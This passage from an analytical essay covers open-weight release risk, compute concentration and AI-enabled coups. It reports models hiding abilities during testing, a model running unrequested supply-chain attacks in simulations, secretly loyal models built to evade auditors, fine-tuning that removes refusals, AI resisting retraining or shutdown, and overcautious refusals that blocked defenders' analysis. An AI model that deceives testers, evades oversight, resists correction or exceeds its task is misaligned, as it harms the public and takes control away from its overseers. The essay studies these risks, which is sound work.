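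Kapoor and colleagues replied, in effect, that nobody had shown how much danger open models added. They proposed six steps for assessing a particular misuse:

1. Identify the threat, including who the attackers are and what resources they have.
2. Establish how serious the threat is without open models.
3. Establish what defences already exist.
4. Look for evidence that open models make the threat worse.
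5. Ask how easily defences could adapt.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

"On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models" (2024) reviewed seven earlier studies of misuse, on subjects from phishing to biological weapons, and found six incomplete. Those six weren't necessarily wrong, but on their own they couldn't show that open models had increased the risk.

The steps gave different results for different threats. Kapoor and colleagues judged the added risk low for tools that search software for security holes, because such tools had existed for a long time and defenders can use them too, often with better access to the systems. They judged the added risk considerable for fake sexual images of real people, because open image models let people without special skills make such pictures on a laptop or phone, users can easily get around the safeguards, and there were already victims.

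They also noted that the framework provides no way to weigh benefits against risks, ignores the downsides of not publishing, and can't cover dangers that nobody has thought of. A footnote sets aside AI takeover as speculative. So two people could agree on all six steps and still reach opposite verdicts. The framework gives little help to someone who judges by survival, since it leaves out the danger that matters most to them.

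The results also depend on the baseline, since a model can look risky compared with a web search but harmless compared with the open models already available. Seger and colleagues avoided the term "frontier" because a dangerous model remains dangerous after better ones overtake it, and they wanted caution even about models behind the frontier.

### The US government decides to wait

In October 2023 President Biden ordered the Commerce Department to study open weights. The department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration received 332 public comments and published *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* in July 2024. The report defines a risk or benefit as marginal only if it is greater than with closed models of the same kind, greater than with smaller models or other technologies, and greater than with weights that are already public.

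The agency found too little evidence either to justify restricting open weights or to rule out future restrictions. It advised the government to collect evidence, evaluate it and be ready to act. Among other things, it wanted officials to measure how long open models take to match the best closed ones. If the gap is long enough, officials can see a dangerous ability in closed models before it appears in a model anyone can download.

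NTIA acknowledged that, under its plan, evidence strong enough to justify restrictions might appear only after developers had built or released dangerous models. It also warned against careless use of marginal risk, since the existence of one unsafe model doesn't make it wise to publish another. Even so, in the fact sheet accompanying the report, NTIA (2024) described its recommendations as supporting the wide availability of powerful models' key components. Because the evidence was inconclusive, this amounts to a choice about whether restricting too early or too late is the worse mistake. Someone who judged by near-term harm could have read the same evidence and asked for restrictions until more was known.

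### DeepSeek's release

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of R1, a model trained to reason through problems step by step. In its paper, as quoted in the blog post *On DeepSeek's r1*, DeepSeek claimed that R1 performed comparably on reasoning tasks to the December 2024 version of OpenAI's closed model o1. It also published an earlier version of R1 and six smaller models, with 1.5 billion to 70 billion parameters, trained on R1's outputs.

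The release suggested that closed models might provide much less warning than officials had hoped. It also made an American restriction less useful. NTIA had noted that if other countries could build such models and didn't restrict them, the risks would continue whatever the United States did. The release also raised the baseline for assessing later releases.

Comparing a model with earlier ones doesn't cover everything, though. In Tse and colleagues' example, R1's better reasoning makes misuse more practical if its safeguards fail, and users can weaken those safeguards further through additional training. A release can therefore become more dangerous after it is assessed, so they want agreed conditions that trigger a new comparison. Writing in November 2026, they found that most evaluations still didn't systematically compare models with existing ones.

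### A case for release that expects 100,000 deaths a year

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, a closed model with safeguards, and said it couldn't rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training make and use biological and similar weapons. Ryan Greenblatt is a researcher at Redwood Research, which works on keeping AI systems under human control. In *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released* (2025), he asked what would happen if a developer published the weights of a model with such abilities.

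He estimated that such releases would kill about 100,000 people a year in expectation, compared with a world in which only closed models with good safeguards had these abilities. Most of the expected deaths come from a small chance of a terrible event. He wrote that COVID-19 killed about 30 million people, and that open models at this level would raise the chance of such a pandemic by "somewhat more than 0.1% per year".

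Those figures don't quite fit together. An added chance of 0.1% times 30 million deaths is 30,000 a year. To get 100,000, the added chance has to be

100,000 ÷ 30,000,000 = 0.33% a year

which is more than three times the figure he gave. A possible explanation is that some attacks would be worse than COVID-19, since a 0.1% chance of 100 million deaths also comes to 100,000. Greenblatt does say that rare, enormous events account for much of the risk. He calls the estimate quite uncertain but believes it is similar to those of relevant experts. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum compared it with history. Epidemics and pandemics killed an average of 0.0287% of the world's population a year between 1900 and 2023, or about 2.4 million people a year at today's population, so another 100,000 would be an increase of about 4%.

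Greenblatt then valued each life at $1 million to $10 million, to allow for the wider economic damage of a pandemic. This puts the cost at $100 billion to $1 trillion a year. To match that, the ordinary benefits of open weights would have to add 0.1% to 1% to world output, which he doubted. If nothing else mattered, he would call these releases harmful.

The risk of AI takeover, which he puts at roughly 30%, changes his verdict. He also expects AI to kill perhaps 20% of humanity on average, through takeover and other causes. Open weights could reduce this danger by letting researchers outside the AI companies run safety experiments that closed models don't allow, such as studying a model's inner workings or retraining it freely. The public would also see more clearly what AI can do, which he thinks might help prevent AI-enabled coups as well. But open weights could also increase the danger,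 mainly because outsiders would use them to make AI more capable, perhaps before anyone can make it safe.

Greenblatt didn't calculate how large the benefit has to be, but it follows from his numbers. About 8 billion people are alive, so 100,000 expected deaths equal a change in the chance that everyone dies of

100,000 ÷ 8,000,000,000 = 0.0000125, or 0.00125 percentage points

The table shows one year of deaths against different effects on that chance.

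| Change in the chance that AI kills everyone | Expected deaths from this change | Total, including 100,000 from pandemics |
|---|---|---|
| Rises by 0.00125 points | +100,000 | +200,000 |
| No change | 0 | +100,000 |
| Falls by 0.00125 points | −100,000 | 0 |
| Falls by 0.01 points | −800,000 | −700,000 |
| Falls by 0.1 points | −8 million | −7.9 million |

If AI will kill 20% of people on average, open weights need to prevent only one in 16,000 of those deaths to offset a year of pandemic risk. Since nobody can withdraw the weights, the risk could last much longer than a year. Ten years at the same level would mean a million expected deaths and raise the break-even to 0.0125 percentage points, which is still tiny compared with a takeover risk of 30%.

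Greenblatt's conclusion would hold even if his estimate of pandemic deaths were ten times too low, provided that open weights reduce takeover risk by a modest amount. That condition is the weak point in his argument, because nobody can measure a change of a few thousandths of a percentage point in the chance of a catastrophe that has never happened. An increase of the same size would double the harm. His case depends on a judgement that safety research and public awareness together reduce the risk more than faster progress increases it.

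### Why near-term harm gives the opposite verdict

If powerful AI is more than a few years away, release is harmful by the near-term harm criterion, which includes the 100,000 extra deaths a year but none of the deaths that the safety research might prevent. The survival criterion gives far more weight to takeover and also includes the loss of all future generations and takeovers that leave people alive but powerless, so the break-even reduction in takeover risk is even smaller than 0.00125 percentage points. This is a criterion reversal because two people could accept all of Greenblatt's forecasts, including a fall in takeover risk, and still disagree about release.

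The disagreement between the two standards depends on an AI takeover coming later than the near-term harms. If AI could take over within the same few years, the resulting deaths would also count as near-term harm, and release would probably be better by that standard too.

Greenblatt's verdict also depends on the facts. He wouldn't accept the deaths from open release if he expected companies and governments to handle later risks competently, because there would be less takeover risk to reduce. The benefits of release would also be much smaller if AI companies gave outside safety researchers better access to closed models. Someone who shares his values can therefore oppose release and campaign for that access instead.

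Greenblatt declines to campaign for release, which he describes as "paying a large tax in blood" for an uncertain reduction in a future risk. He thinks a company that published such a model would be acting aggressively and on its own authority, unless an impartial and legitimate body, such as a well-informed citizens' assembly, had made the decision. But he also thinks that people mainly worried about takeover shouldn't campaign against release, because they would be opposing something that probably helps their cause and making enemies among the many supporters of open models. He wants them to press companies to keep their safety promises and be honest about dangers.

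He also recommends two ways to reduce deaths. Companies that publish such models should leave virology texts out of the training data, which he guessed might cut the risk to a half or a third. Firms that make DNA to order should screen their customers and orders, which he thought could remove most of the risk at this level of ability. These measures improve the result by both criteria, so supporters and opponents of release can agree on them.

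### Objections to the estimate

Several commenters on the forum LessWrong doubted the benefits. One had looked for safety research that used the weights of DeepSeek's largest models and found very little. Researchers mostly used much smaller ones, including an 8-billion-parameter model from the R1 release. If so, developers could publish small models, which would take longer to become dangerous, and keep the largest ones closed with little loss to safety research. Greenblatt replied that researchers did use models with 70 billion parameters, which could be close to the frontier, and that he expected them to use larger ones. He agreed that the question was very uncertain and saw a substantial chance that further open models would hardly matter.

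This objection weakens his argument more than the small break-even suggests. If the alternative is no open models, a very small benefit from open weights is enough to justify 100,000 deaths. But if small models provide nearly all the research benefit, only the additional benefit from the largest models can justify those deaths.

Another commenter doubted that there were many dangerous people. The security expert Bruce Schneier once held a contest for ideas about how terrorists could do enormous damage cheaply, and there are plenty of such ideas, but real terrorists rarely try them. Greenblatt accepted that a shortage of capable attackers greatly reduces the risk. But he thought a few slightly competent attempts would be enough to justify probabilities as low as his, and it is hard to be confident that nobody will try.

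By the survival criterion, the most damaging objection is that a powerful model might hide its abilities during a company's internal tests. The company would then publish it by mistake, and copies could spread and run outside human control. The commenter who raised this thought it was the main way publishing models at the current level could lead to extinction. Greenblatt had guessed in his post that large companies and governments would probably stop publishing weights before models became that dangerous, though he acknowledged that they might underestimate the models. Tse and colleagues report that frontier models increasingly behave differently in tests and in real use, which makes such a mistake more plausible. An added extinction risk of 0.00125 percentage points from a release would cancel a research benefit of the same size.

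### The levels at which the sign turns

Greenblatt set out when his verdict on publishing weights would change.

| What the model can do, or what has changed | His verdict on publishing weights |
|---|---|
| It significantly helps amateurs make biological weapons | Probably good overall, at a high cost in lives |
| It significantly speeds up AI research, perhaps making progress in algorithms 1.5 times as fast | Probably bad |
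| It can copy itself, obtain resources and keep running without people | Probably bad |
| It significantly speeds up the development of new biological weapons | Probably bad, but he is less sure |
| The release reveals important methods that rivals don't yet know | Bad, though companies leak so much that this rarely settles the matter |
| Researchers have largely solved the problem of AI systems with harmful goals | Possibly good again, depending on the danger of biological weapons |

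Apart from the first row, these are factual reversals. Someone who judges by near-term harm would probably turn against release at the first level, when models begin to help amateurs. People using either standard may approve of releasing weaker models, and will probably object once models speed up AI research a lot. The criterion reversal exists only between these two levels, and nobody knows how quickly models will pass from one to the other.

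### OpenAI's worst-case test

In August 2025 OpenAI published the weights of two language models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company asked whether attackers could train the larger model to its "High" level of danger in biology, chemistry or hacking, and whether releasing the model would significantly advance what open models could do in biology. In biology, "High" means the model could give novices real help in making known biological threats.

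In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) simulated an attacker with expert knowledge and millions of dollars for computing, but without the means to build an equal model from scratch. They made a version of OpenAI's larger open-weight model that no longer refused harmful requests, then trained it to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. OpenAI kept these versions private.

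The training raised biology scores substantially, partly because the model had stopped refusing. The modified model did slightly better on one of OpenAI's own tests, and worse on the others, than the company's closed model o3, which OpenAI had already judged to be below High. It was still much worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures. In tests by SecureBio, a non-profit concerned with biological threats, it did about as well as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points better than an updated DeepSeek R1 that could search the web.

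Training the model for hacking barely improved its performance. It couldn't complete any of the simulated network attacks without hints, and neither could o3. Most of its failures came from poor planning and tool use, not from ignorance of computer security. OpenAI's safety advisers concluded that the model hadn't reached the High capability level even after this training. On most biology tests, another open model already scored about as well, so the release seemed to add little to what was already available.

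The comparison probably made gpt-oss look somewhat riskier than it was, since Wallace and colleagues didn't give rival open models the same special training. The written tests also can't show whether a novice could handle real viruses. One commenter with laboratory experience pointed out that much of that skill is manual and very hard to write down. That may be reassuring, but it means the tests don't measure how many people the model might help.

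OpenAI had also tried one of the protective measures Greenblatt favoured, filtering hazardous biological material from the training data and roughly halving several biology collections. The model's biology results still matched those of a similar OpenAI model whose biology collections had not been cut in this way. Stricter filtering might work better, but this result does not support the hope of cutting the risk to a half or a third.

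Greenblatt's June argument implied that a model at this level could do good overall despite causing deaths. When gpt-oss came out, he tentatively supported the release and expected Redwood to find the model useful in its research, but the expected deaths, perhaps 2,000, made him reluctant to endorse it strongly. He thought there was about a 25% chance that the model would turn out to meet OpenAI's High threshold, and a 35% chance for o3, which OpenAI had used as a safe point of comparison. The expected deaths still count against the release by the near-term harm criterion.

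His figure was low partly because other developers had already published similar models. If OpenAI had been the only one, or if the others had been just as careful, he would have expected the release to cause more deaths. Each developer can therefore cite the others' releases to conclude that its own adds little danger. To guard against this, Wallace and colleagues urged developers to consider a model's absolute danger as well as the danger it adds. As an invented example, if each of 20 releases raises the yearly chance of a catastrophic attack by 0.02 percentage points, together they raise it by 0.4 points.

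## Concentrated computing power and restricted access, 2024 to 2026

Instead of publishing a model's weights, governments and companies can keep computing power in a few places that officials can watch and give only vetted people access to the strongest AI abilities. Anyone judging by survival or near-term harm has reason to favor this, since a regulator can supervise ten companies much more easily than ten thousand. It is risky by the liberty criterion, because those ten companies, or the government supervising them, may end up with abilities that nobody else can resist.

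### Why large holders are easier to oversee

In February 2024, *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* argued that compute is easier to govern than data, algorithms or skilled people, the other inputs needed to build an AI model. Officials can detect compute, because a large training run needs thousands of specialised chips and substantial power and cooling equipment. Only about 140 data centres of more than 100 megawatts existed in 2023. Officials can also restrict access to compute, because whoever has the chips can disconnect a user. By contrast, anyone can copy a published algorithm, and in the 1970s the US government tried and failed to restrict the RSA encryption method.

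Officials can also measure compute by counting chips and looking up their speed. Talent is much harder to measure, and controlling where skilled people work would intrude on their freedom. Finally, the supply chain is concentrated. Most of the best AI chips come from the Taiwanese company TSMC, which relies on machines that only ASML makes. Nvidia had over 90% of the market for data-centre graphics chips.

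Rules on this scale can leave ordinary users alone. In 2022, data-centre AI chips were fewer than one in 400,000 of all the chips that the industry produced. A US executive order of October 2023 set a reporting threshold of 10²⁶ training operations, and the paper estimates that renting so much compute would cost at least $100 million. Its own inputs give a much higher figure. An H100 chip performs up to 9.9 × 10¹⁴ operations a second and might average 30% of that, so the run takes

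10²⁶ ÷ (0.3 × 9.9 × 10¹⁴) = 3.4 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds

or about 94 million chip-hours. At the paper's price of $5.60 an hour, that comes to about $520 million, enough to keep 43,000 chips busy for 90 days. (The $100 million fits GPT-4, which took about a fifth as many operations.)

With this information, a government could require the few large cloud companies to identify their biggest customers and cut off any that trained a dangerous model without the required safety tests. Regulating only how people use finished models would be weaker, because copies can run on so little compute that nobody could find them all, and a model might do damage inside the company that trained it before its release.

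Outsiders can already do some of the work of detecting large AI data centers. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) uses satellite images, building permits and company statements, and sometimes infers a site's power from its visible cooling equipment. The estimates should be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time.

Oversight based on a compute threshold misses some dangers. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, needed fewer than 10²³ operations, so a specialised biological model could be dangerous and still fall far below the threshold. Algorithms also improve, so each year developers can reach a given level of ability with less compute, although the most capable models will probably still need the most. The executive order lasted only until January 2025. Ansari points out that the American, European and British approaches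 have all relied on compute figures that developers report themselves.

### How few holders there are

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI, whose data miss some owners. The first four spent a combined $413 billion on capital investment in 2025, up from $224 billion in 2024. Quartz (2026) reported projections of $600 billion to $700 billion for 2026, and Tom's Hardware (2026) reported a projection of $725 billion.

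New Carlisle, which Amazon and Anthropic run, was the largest site that Epoch AI tracked in November 2026, at about 1,037 megawatts. Colossus 2 had about 946 and OpenAI's Stargate site at Abilene about 824. The city of San Diego uses about 800 on average. Given the margin of error, New Carlisle could be from about 740 to 1,450 megawatts, so the order of the top three is uncertain. Epoch AI calculates that the computing capacity of the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, more than tripling each year.

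However, the company that owns compute isn't always the one that uses it. SpaceXAI owns Colossus 1, but its competitor Anthropic uses it. In another analysis, Epoch AI notes that the top laboratories don't use much of the world's AI compute. That could change within a few years. OpenAI's computing power has grown about fourfold a year, while the world's stock tripled in 2025, so OpenAI's share rose by about a third that year. Anthropic's computing power is probably growing even faster.

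The market for models is concentrated too. The investment firm Menlo Ventures estimates that three providers account for about 88% of US companies' use of AI models through online interfaces. Hrant Kostanyan cites this estimate in the World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI* (2026) to argue that a few firms can dictate prices and terms. Kostanyan works for Reflection, which has a commercial interest in open-weight models. The estimate also leaves out models that companies download and run themselves, so it overstates the three providers' share of the whole market.

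### What exclusive access makes possible

The chips that a regulator can easily find and switch off are also easy for a small group to control. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, examine how such a group could use AI to take over a state, even an established democracy. They are concerned with systems better than top human experts at hacking, weapons design and strategy, which did not exist when they wrote. Besides AI systems loyal to one leader, openly or in secret, they describe the danger of exclusive access, which could develop like this:

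1. One project gets far ahead. Rivals can't afford to keep up, or AI speeds up its own development, or a government merges the leading companies.
2. The project withholds its strongest abilities from the public, often for good safety reasons. As AI replaces its researchers, fewer employees have access either, but a chief executive or head of state can demand an unrestricted version.
3. The people with access use it to gain power. They might hack into the army's automated weapons, design new ones without human staff who could report them, or plan a campaign to dismantle legal checks on their power.
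4. Nobody else can respond in time, because their own AI is too weak to find the security holes or work out what is happening.

A coup needs much less force than a war. Some coups have succeeded with a few battalions because other units stayed out of the way. A group with superior hacking tools could break into military communications and make it look as if its coup had already succeeded.

Compute determines how much work such a group could direct. By 2030, Davidson and colleagues expect the largest AI company to have about 10²³ operations a second. Estimates for the human brain range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷, so if AI were as efficient as the brain, the company could run

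10²³ ÷ 10¹⁷ = 1 million, up to 10²³ ÷ 10¹³ = 10 billion

human-level systems. Since these could work around the clock, they would do as much as 5 million to 50 billion people. The world has about 20 million full-time researchers. At the low end, the company would have a quarter of the world's research labour, which would overwhelm rivals only if it concentrated on a few fields such as hacking. Davidson and colleagues think the upper end is more plausible.

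The weakest step in the argument is probably the first. Its proponents acknowledge that the number of groups training the most expensive models rose from four in the two decades before 2020 to more than twenty afterwards. The cost of matching an existing model falls quickly, and stolen weights could spread abilities further. In June, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by about four months since January. If that continues, abilities found only in the best closed models will soon appear in open-weight ones.

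A four-month lead could matter much more if AI automated its own research. Davidson estimates a 40% chance that the first four months after full automation would bring as much progress as three years at recent rates. Positions on concentrated compute can depend on this factual question, so someone who cares mainly about liberty could accept concentrated compute today but oppose it as full automation approaches.

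A strategy can help by one standard and harm by another even if people agree on the forecasts. If concentrating computing power in three companies made an uncontrollable AI less likely but made it more likely that one of their leaders would seize control of the state, the concentration would be good judged by survival alone and bad judged by liberty alone.

### What it costs to share access

To prevent exclusive access, Davidson and colleagues propose sharing the strongest AI abilities among several parties, with different rules for each ability. The table adds the main drawbacks, which depend on who would gain access.

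| Ability | Who should have it | What sharing could cost |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking | People who defend critical systems first, then more users | A defender could exploit a security hole instead of closing it, and later release reaches criminals |
| Military research | No wide sharing, but several government bodies oversee it | More officials could leak weapons designs |
| AI research | Employees, outside auditors and government testing institutes | More people could speed up AI or pass on methods before safety research catches up |
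| Strategy and planning | Usually the public, or at least all political parties and foreign governments | Criminals and propagandists could plan better too |

These harms are mostly modest when outsiders use a model through a monitored interface, because they never receive its weights. Keeping several frontier projects instead of one is the most harmful remedy by the survival criterion. Davidson and colleagues concede that a single national project could reduce racing, spend more on safety, and better protect the weights from foreign spies and AI systems trying to escape. They still recommend avoiding one unless other risks make it necessary. If a government does create one, they want legislators and courts to oversee it, several organisations to sell access to its models, and no one person to have too much authority.

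They also want companies to tell outsiders what their models can do and how they use their compute. According to *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, such information could help competitors and rival states judge how much they would have to spend to match a model, and leaks could intensify the race. This risk is smaller if companies give the sensitive details only to auditors and a few legislators from every major party, as Davidson and colleagues suggest.

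A small model shows how the success criterion affects the right number of holders. Suppose that each holder adds a points to the chance that a dangerous ability leaks. Suppose also that the chance of one of them seizing power is b points divided by the number of holders, n, because each can expose or resist the others. If a seizure is w times as bad as a leak, the expected harm is

H = a × n + w × b / n

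which is lowest when n = √(w × b / a). Let a be 0.2 and b be 1 (invented figures). Someone who thinks the two dangers are equally bad should want about two holders, and someone who thinks a seizure is 20 times as bad should want ten. Only a person who considers a seizure less than 0.4 times as bad as a leak should prefer a single holder. The dispute is therefore largely about how many parties should have access. But the formula assumes that the holders are independent, which ten companies that rent from the same landlord or answer to the same president may not be.

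### Claude Mythos and GPT-6 Astra

In spring 2026, Anthropic decided that its new model, Claude Mythos, was too dangerous for public release. Britain's AI Security Institute had found that the model could carry out multi-stage cyberattacks, and could find and exploit security holes by itself. Anthropic limited access to its own staff, a few outside customers, and then the members of Project Glasswing, who were to use the model for defence. Glasswing's members included Apple, Google, Amazon's cloud business and JPMorgan Chase. Anthropic argued that defending the world's computer systems might take years, while AI could advance substantially within months.

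OpenAI restricted some of GPT-6 Astra's abilities instead of the whole model. On 1 September, it classed Astra as its first model at the "Critical" level for hacking, the top level in its own safety framework. Two days later, it began giving Astra to selected organisations, and planned to extend it to paying ChatGPT users within days. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests. Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) that only a small group of testers would get the full abilities. OpenAI said in *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) that it planned to expand access through a programme called Daybreak, with looser safeguards for hacking.

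Some evidence supports the caution. The British institute tested a pre-release version of Astra with OpenAI's filters for hacking requests switched off. In 29.2% of simulated runs, the model completed an unrequested attack on targets outside its task, through their software suppliers. An earlier OpenAI model did so in 6.3%, as The Next Web reported in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). By the near-term harm criterion, it makes sense to let defenders permanently close security holes before criminals get tools like these, although no one can count the attacks that the restrictions prevented.

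Gated release also suits the liberty criterion better than it may seem, because it spreads power more widely than secrecy would, though less widely than publication. If Anthropic had kept Mythos entirely to itself, only one company would have had it. Project Glasswing gave others access, and it follows the advice of Davidson and colleagues to give hacking abilities to defenders first. It also built working relationships between AI developers and the operators of essential systems before any emergency.

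The main objection is that Anthropic decided which systems mattered enough to protect and whom to trust, with no agreed public standard and no voters to answer to. Amazon and Google are also among the five companies that own most of the world's AI compute, and Amazon runs Anthropic's largest data centre. Their business interest in staying on good terms with Anthropic may make them weaker checks on it than a legislature or a university would be. Davidson and colleagues want several parties to monitor even defensive hacking, so that nobody can secretly keep a security hole for later use.

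Restricting access also doesn't protect the public from the developer itself. OpenAI's own experimental models carried out the July attack on Hugging Face. When Hugging Face's staff tried to reconstruct the attack, the leading closed models refused to analyse the evidence because their safeguards wrongly flagged the work as hacking, Kostanyan writes in the World Economic Forum article. The staff used GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, instead. He concludes that restrictions hamper defenders and that open weights are the solution. But the episode supports vetted access just as well, provided that developers approve defenders before they are attacked. Hugging Face needed a model without the public safeguards, and approved access to a closed one would have served about as well as downloading an open one.

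So far, the dispute over Mythos and Astra is more about facts than values. Neither model is known to have helped anyone seize power, and both are weaker than the systems Davidson and colleagues have in mind. Most people who value liberty could accept a restriction of a few months while defenders catch up. The objection becomes much stronger if each new model is restricted to the same few companies, because they would then always have the best tools.

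### Countries with little compute

Most of the large data centres that Epoch AI tracks are in the United States, even though it uses a lower size threshold elsewhere to keep its coverage balanced. A government can easily govern compute only if it has power over the companies that make, own or rent out the chips. The US government can order Nvidia or Amazon to cut off a customer. Most other governments rely on access that others can cut off, as the foreign users of Mythos 5 learned in June.

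Vetted access can still benefit these countries. If Apple uses Mythos to find and fix a flaw in its phones, the repair protects users everywhere. A national payment system that runs on locally written software gets no such help unless its operator also has access, and the country's officials have no vote on who gets it. By the fairness criterion, this counts against the arrangement even if Anthropic chooses wisely, because people in poorer countries would depend on an American company's judgement for their security.

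*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* suggests that policymakers could redistribute compute between and within countries. Giving poorer countries time on supervised data centres would spread the benefits without making training runs harder to monitor, though the owners could still withdraw access. Helping those countries build their own data centres would give them more control but leave regulators with more sites to monitor.

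Kostanyan proposes that countries invest in their own open-weight models. This may work for countries that can afford the compute, and it would also be in his employer's interest.

Exclusion could also make oversight harder if it pushes countries to make their own chips, as Vipra expects chip controls to do, because regulators abroad couldn't track or cut off those chips. According to the 2024 paper, building a separate supply chain would be extremely difficult even for China, and smaller countries have little chance of managing it alone. The countries with the strongest complaint about fairness are therefore mostly those that would do the least damage to the system by leaving, so the large holders of computing power have little reason to make concessions to them.

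## Obedient AI judged by liberty, suffering and AI welfare, 2025 to 2026

The few companies that hold most of the compute also decide whom their AI systems obey. Making AI do what its developers intend could keep it from taking over from people, but it also helps whoever gives the orders. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung had already warned that techniques for making AI obey could reduce the risk of takeover but increase the risk of misuse. Other objections come from people who care most about preventing suffering, and from people who suspect that AI systems have interests of their own.

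### Coups without accomplices

Amodei feared that AI could free a dictator from depending on people who might refuse orders. A coup leader depends on such people too, and any of them can also warn somebody.

If a plot needs 500 people and each independently has a 1% chance of exposing it, the chance that nobody does is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%. If obedient AI systems do all but 20 of the jobs, the chance rises to 0.99²⁰, or about 82%. The figures are invented, but they show why an obedient workforce matters so much to the liberty criterion, since each person a leader can replace is one fewer who might refuse.

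Davidson and colleagues describe two kinds of loyalty that would have this effect. An AI system with a singular loyalty openly serves one person, as a robot army might serve a head of state. Other people can at least see the arrangement and object to it. A system with a secret loyalty appears to serve its users while serving someone else. One could spread like this:

1. A chief executive, or a few engineers, train a model to advance their interests when it matters and to behave normally the rest of the time.
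2. The company sells the model to ministries, armed forces and other businesses, whose ordinary tests find nothing wrong.
3. The model helps to build its successors and trains the same loyalty into them.
4. In a crisis, copies in many institutions act together for the person they secretly serve.

The second and third steps are the uncertain ones, because the loyalty has to survive further training and inspection by people looking for it. An executive with exclusive access to the best AI would have an advantage, since the AI could help hide the loyalty from inspectors with weaker tools.

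### Whether a human ruler would be worse

Davidson leans towards thinking that AI that takes power for itself is not clearly worse than obedient AI. If it were, obedient AI's effect on liberty would matter less. Evolution often favoured selfishness and cruelty in people, who still benefit from them when nobody is watching. Developers can monitor an AI system's behaviour much more closely, monitor its reasoning to some extent, and reward it only for acting well. A human ruler may be vengeful or sadistic, while an AI with strange goals has no particular reason to torment anyone. Davidson also expects an AI able to take over to make fewer catastrophic blunders, although a human ruler who took its advice might do as well.

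However, the comparison should be between the AI systems and the people that are likely to seize power, and the average AI and the average person are not. Suppose that minds are scored on how good their values are, and the scores follow bell curves. AI systems average 70 with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 30, and people average 50 with a standard deviation of 10. If only minds that score below 40 would seize power, the AI systems that do so average about 24, and the people about 35. The AI systems have better values on average, but those that seize power have worse values than the people who do, because AI values vary more.

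Davidson raises this difficulty himself, using a graph rather than these invented numbers, and then questions the cut-off. Whether a mind seizes power depends less on how good its ultimate goals are than on whether it respects laws and other people's authority. Developers might give an AI kind goals but fail to make it accept correction. If willingness to seize power were unrelated to the quality of a mind's goals, the averages among those that took over would still be 70 and 50. The truth is probably between this case and the cut-off, since a failure in one part of training suggests failures in others.

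Davidson's biggest doubt is about how future systems will be trained. They may learn mostly from automated tasks that reward them for finishing work efficiently, with only a little training in kindness. An AI trained this way might fill the future with efficient activity that is worth almost nothing to anyone.

One commenter on Davidson's LessWrong note argued that training can't distinguish good goals from bad ones in a very capable system, because any such system would behave well until it had a chance to take over. If so, the good behavior of current models is weak evidence of what a future one would do with power. Another pointed out that systems trained by trial and error have repeatedly learned goals their designers didn't intend. A third thought Davidson was right if alignment turns out to be easy, but wrong if it turns out to be hard.

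They also disagreed about extinction. Almost no one wants humanity to die out, and even a tyrant usually wants people around to admire or fear him. As long as people survive, his regime might fall. An opponent replied that earlier conquerors needed other people's cooperation, but a ruler with advanced AI would not need it. He could replace his subjects with machines he found better company. He might also use AI to extend his life and protect himself from assassins, which would remove two of the usual ways tyrannies end.

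Most of this dispute is about facts. But the survival and flourishing criteria would still favour opposite outcomes if everyone agreed that an AI that took over would govern kindly, and that the person who would otherwise use AI to take over would be cruel. Only the AI takeover would fail the survival criterion, because it would permanently disempower humanity, yet it would be the better outcome by the flourishing criterion.

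### AI that refuses to help

Davidson and colleagues want AI developers to write and enforce rules against misuse and to audit their systems for secret loyalties. They want governments to buy AI for critical purposes from several independent suppliers, so that a secret loyalty in one company's AI can't compromise every critical system. In an interview for the Future of Life Institute podcast, Davidson proposed building AI systems that follow the law and company rules instead of the commands of a president or chief executive, and that report suspicious activity to several powerful people. A separate filter would block harmful requests.

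One gap in this plan is that developers make versions of their models that never refuse, partly to test how dangerous the models could be. Anyone who controlled such a version could bypass all the rules. When Davidson and colleagues presented their report on the Alignment Forum, a commenter suggested training the rules in so early that no such version would need to exist. The reply called this plausible and added that developers could make special versions for particular tests and delete them afterwards.

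Asking a model whether it has a secret loyalty is a poor test, because it may not admit to one. Auditors can instead examine the model's internal workings, which has revealed deliberately planted objectives in experiments. It is not known whether this would work on a model whose makers had trained it to defeat inspection.

A more basic worry is that an AI that disobeys a plotter might also disobey someone trying to fix it. Engineers need to be able to retrain a faulty system or switch it off, but it could mistake them for plotters. Letting an AI disobey plotters could therefore make it harder to correct, and how much harder depends on what the AI is allowed to do.

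| Response to an order that would help a coup | Protection against the coup | Cost to human correction |
|---|---|---|
| It declines, but accepts retraining and shutdown | Limited, because the plotter can retrain it | Small, apart from mistaken refusals |
| It also reports the order to several overseers | Greater, if the overseers are independent of the plotter | Moderate, because false reports could disrupt legitimate work |
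| It resists retraining or shutdown | Greatest, if it has understood the situation | Severe, because a dangerous system would resist in the same way |

The first two responses seem worth having, but the third defeats much of the purpose of obedience. Developers can make the first two more effective by requiring several people to approve any retraining, so that a chief executive can't quietly remove the refusals. The company's procedures then protect against a plotter, and the AI never has to decide whether to fight its own engineers.

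Another weakness of loyalty to the law is that leaders can exploit loopholes. Davidson and colleagues warn that AI could help a leader find them in constitutional safeguards. If a president persuaded a compliant legislature to abolish term limits, the president's orders would be lawful, and an AI that followed only the letter of the law would carry them out.

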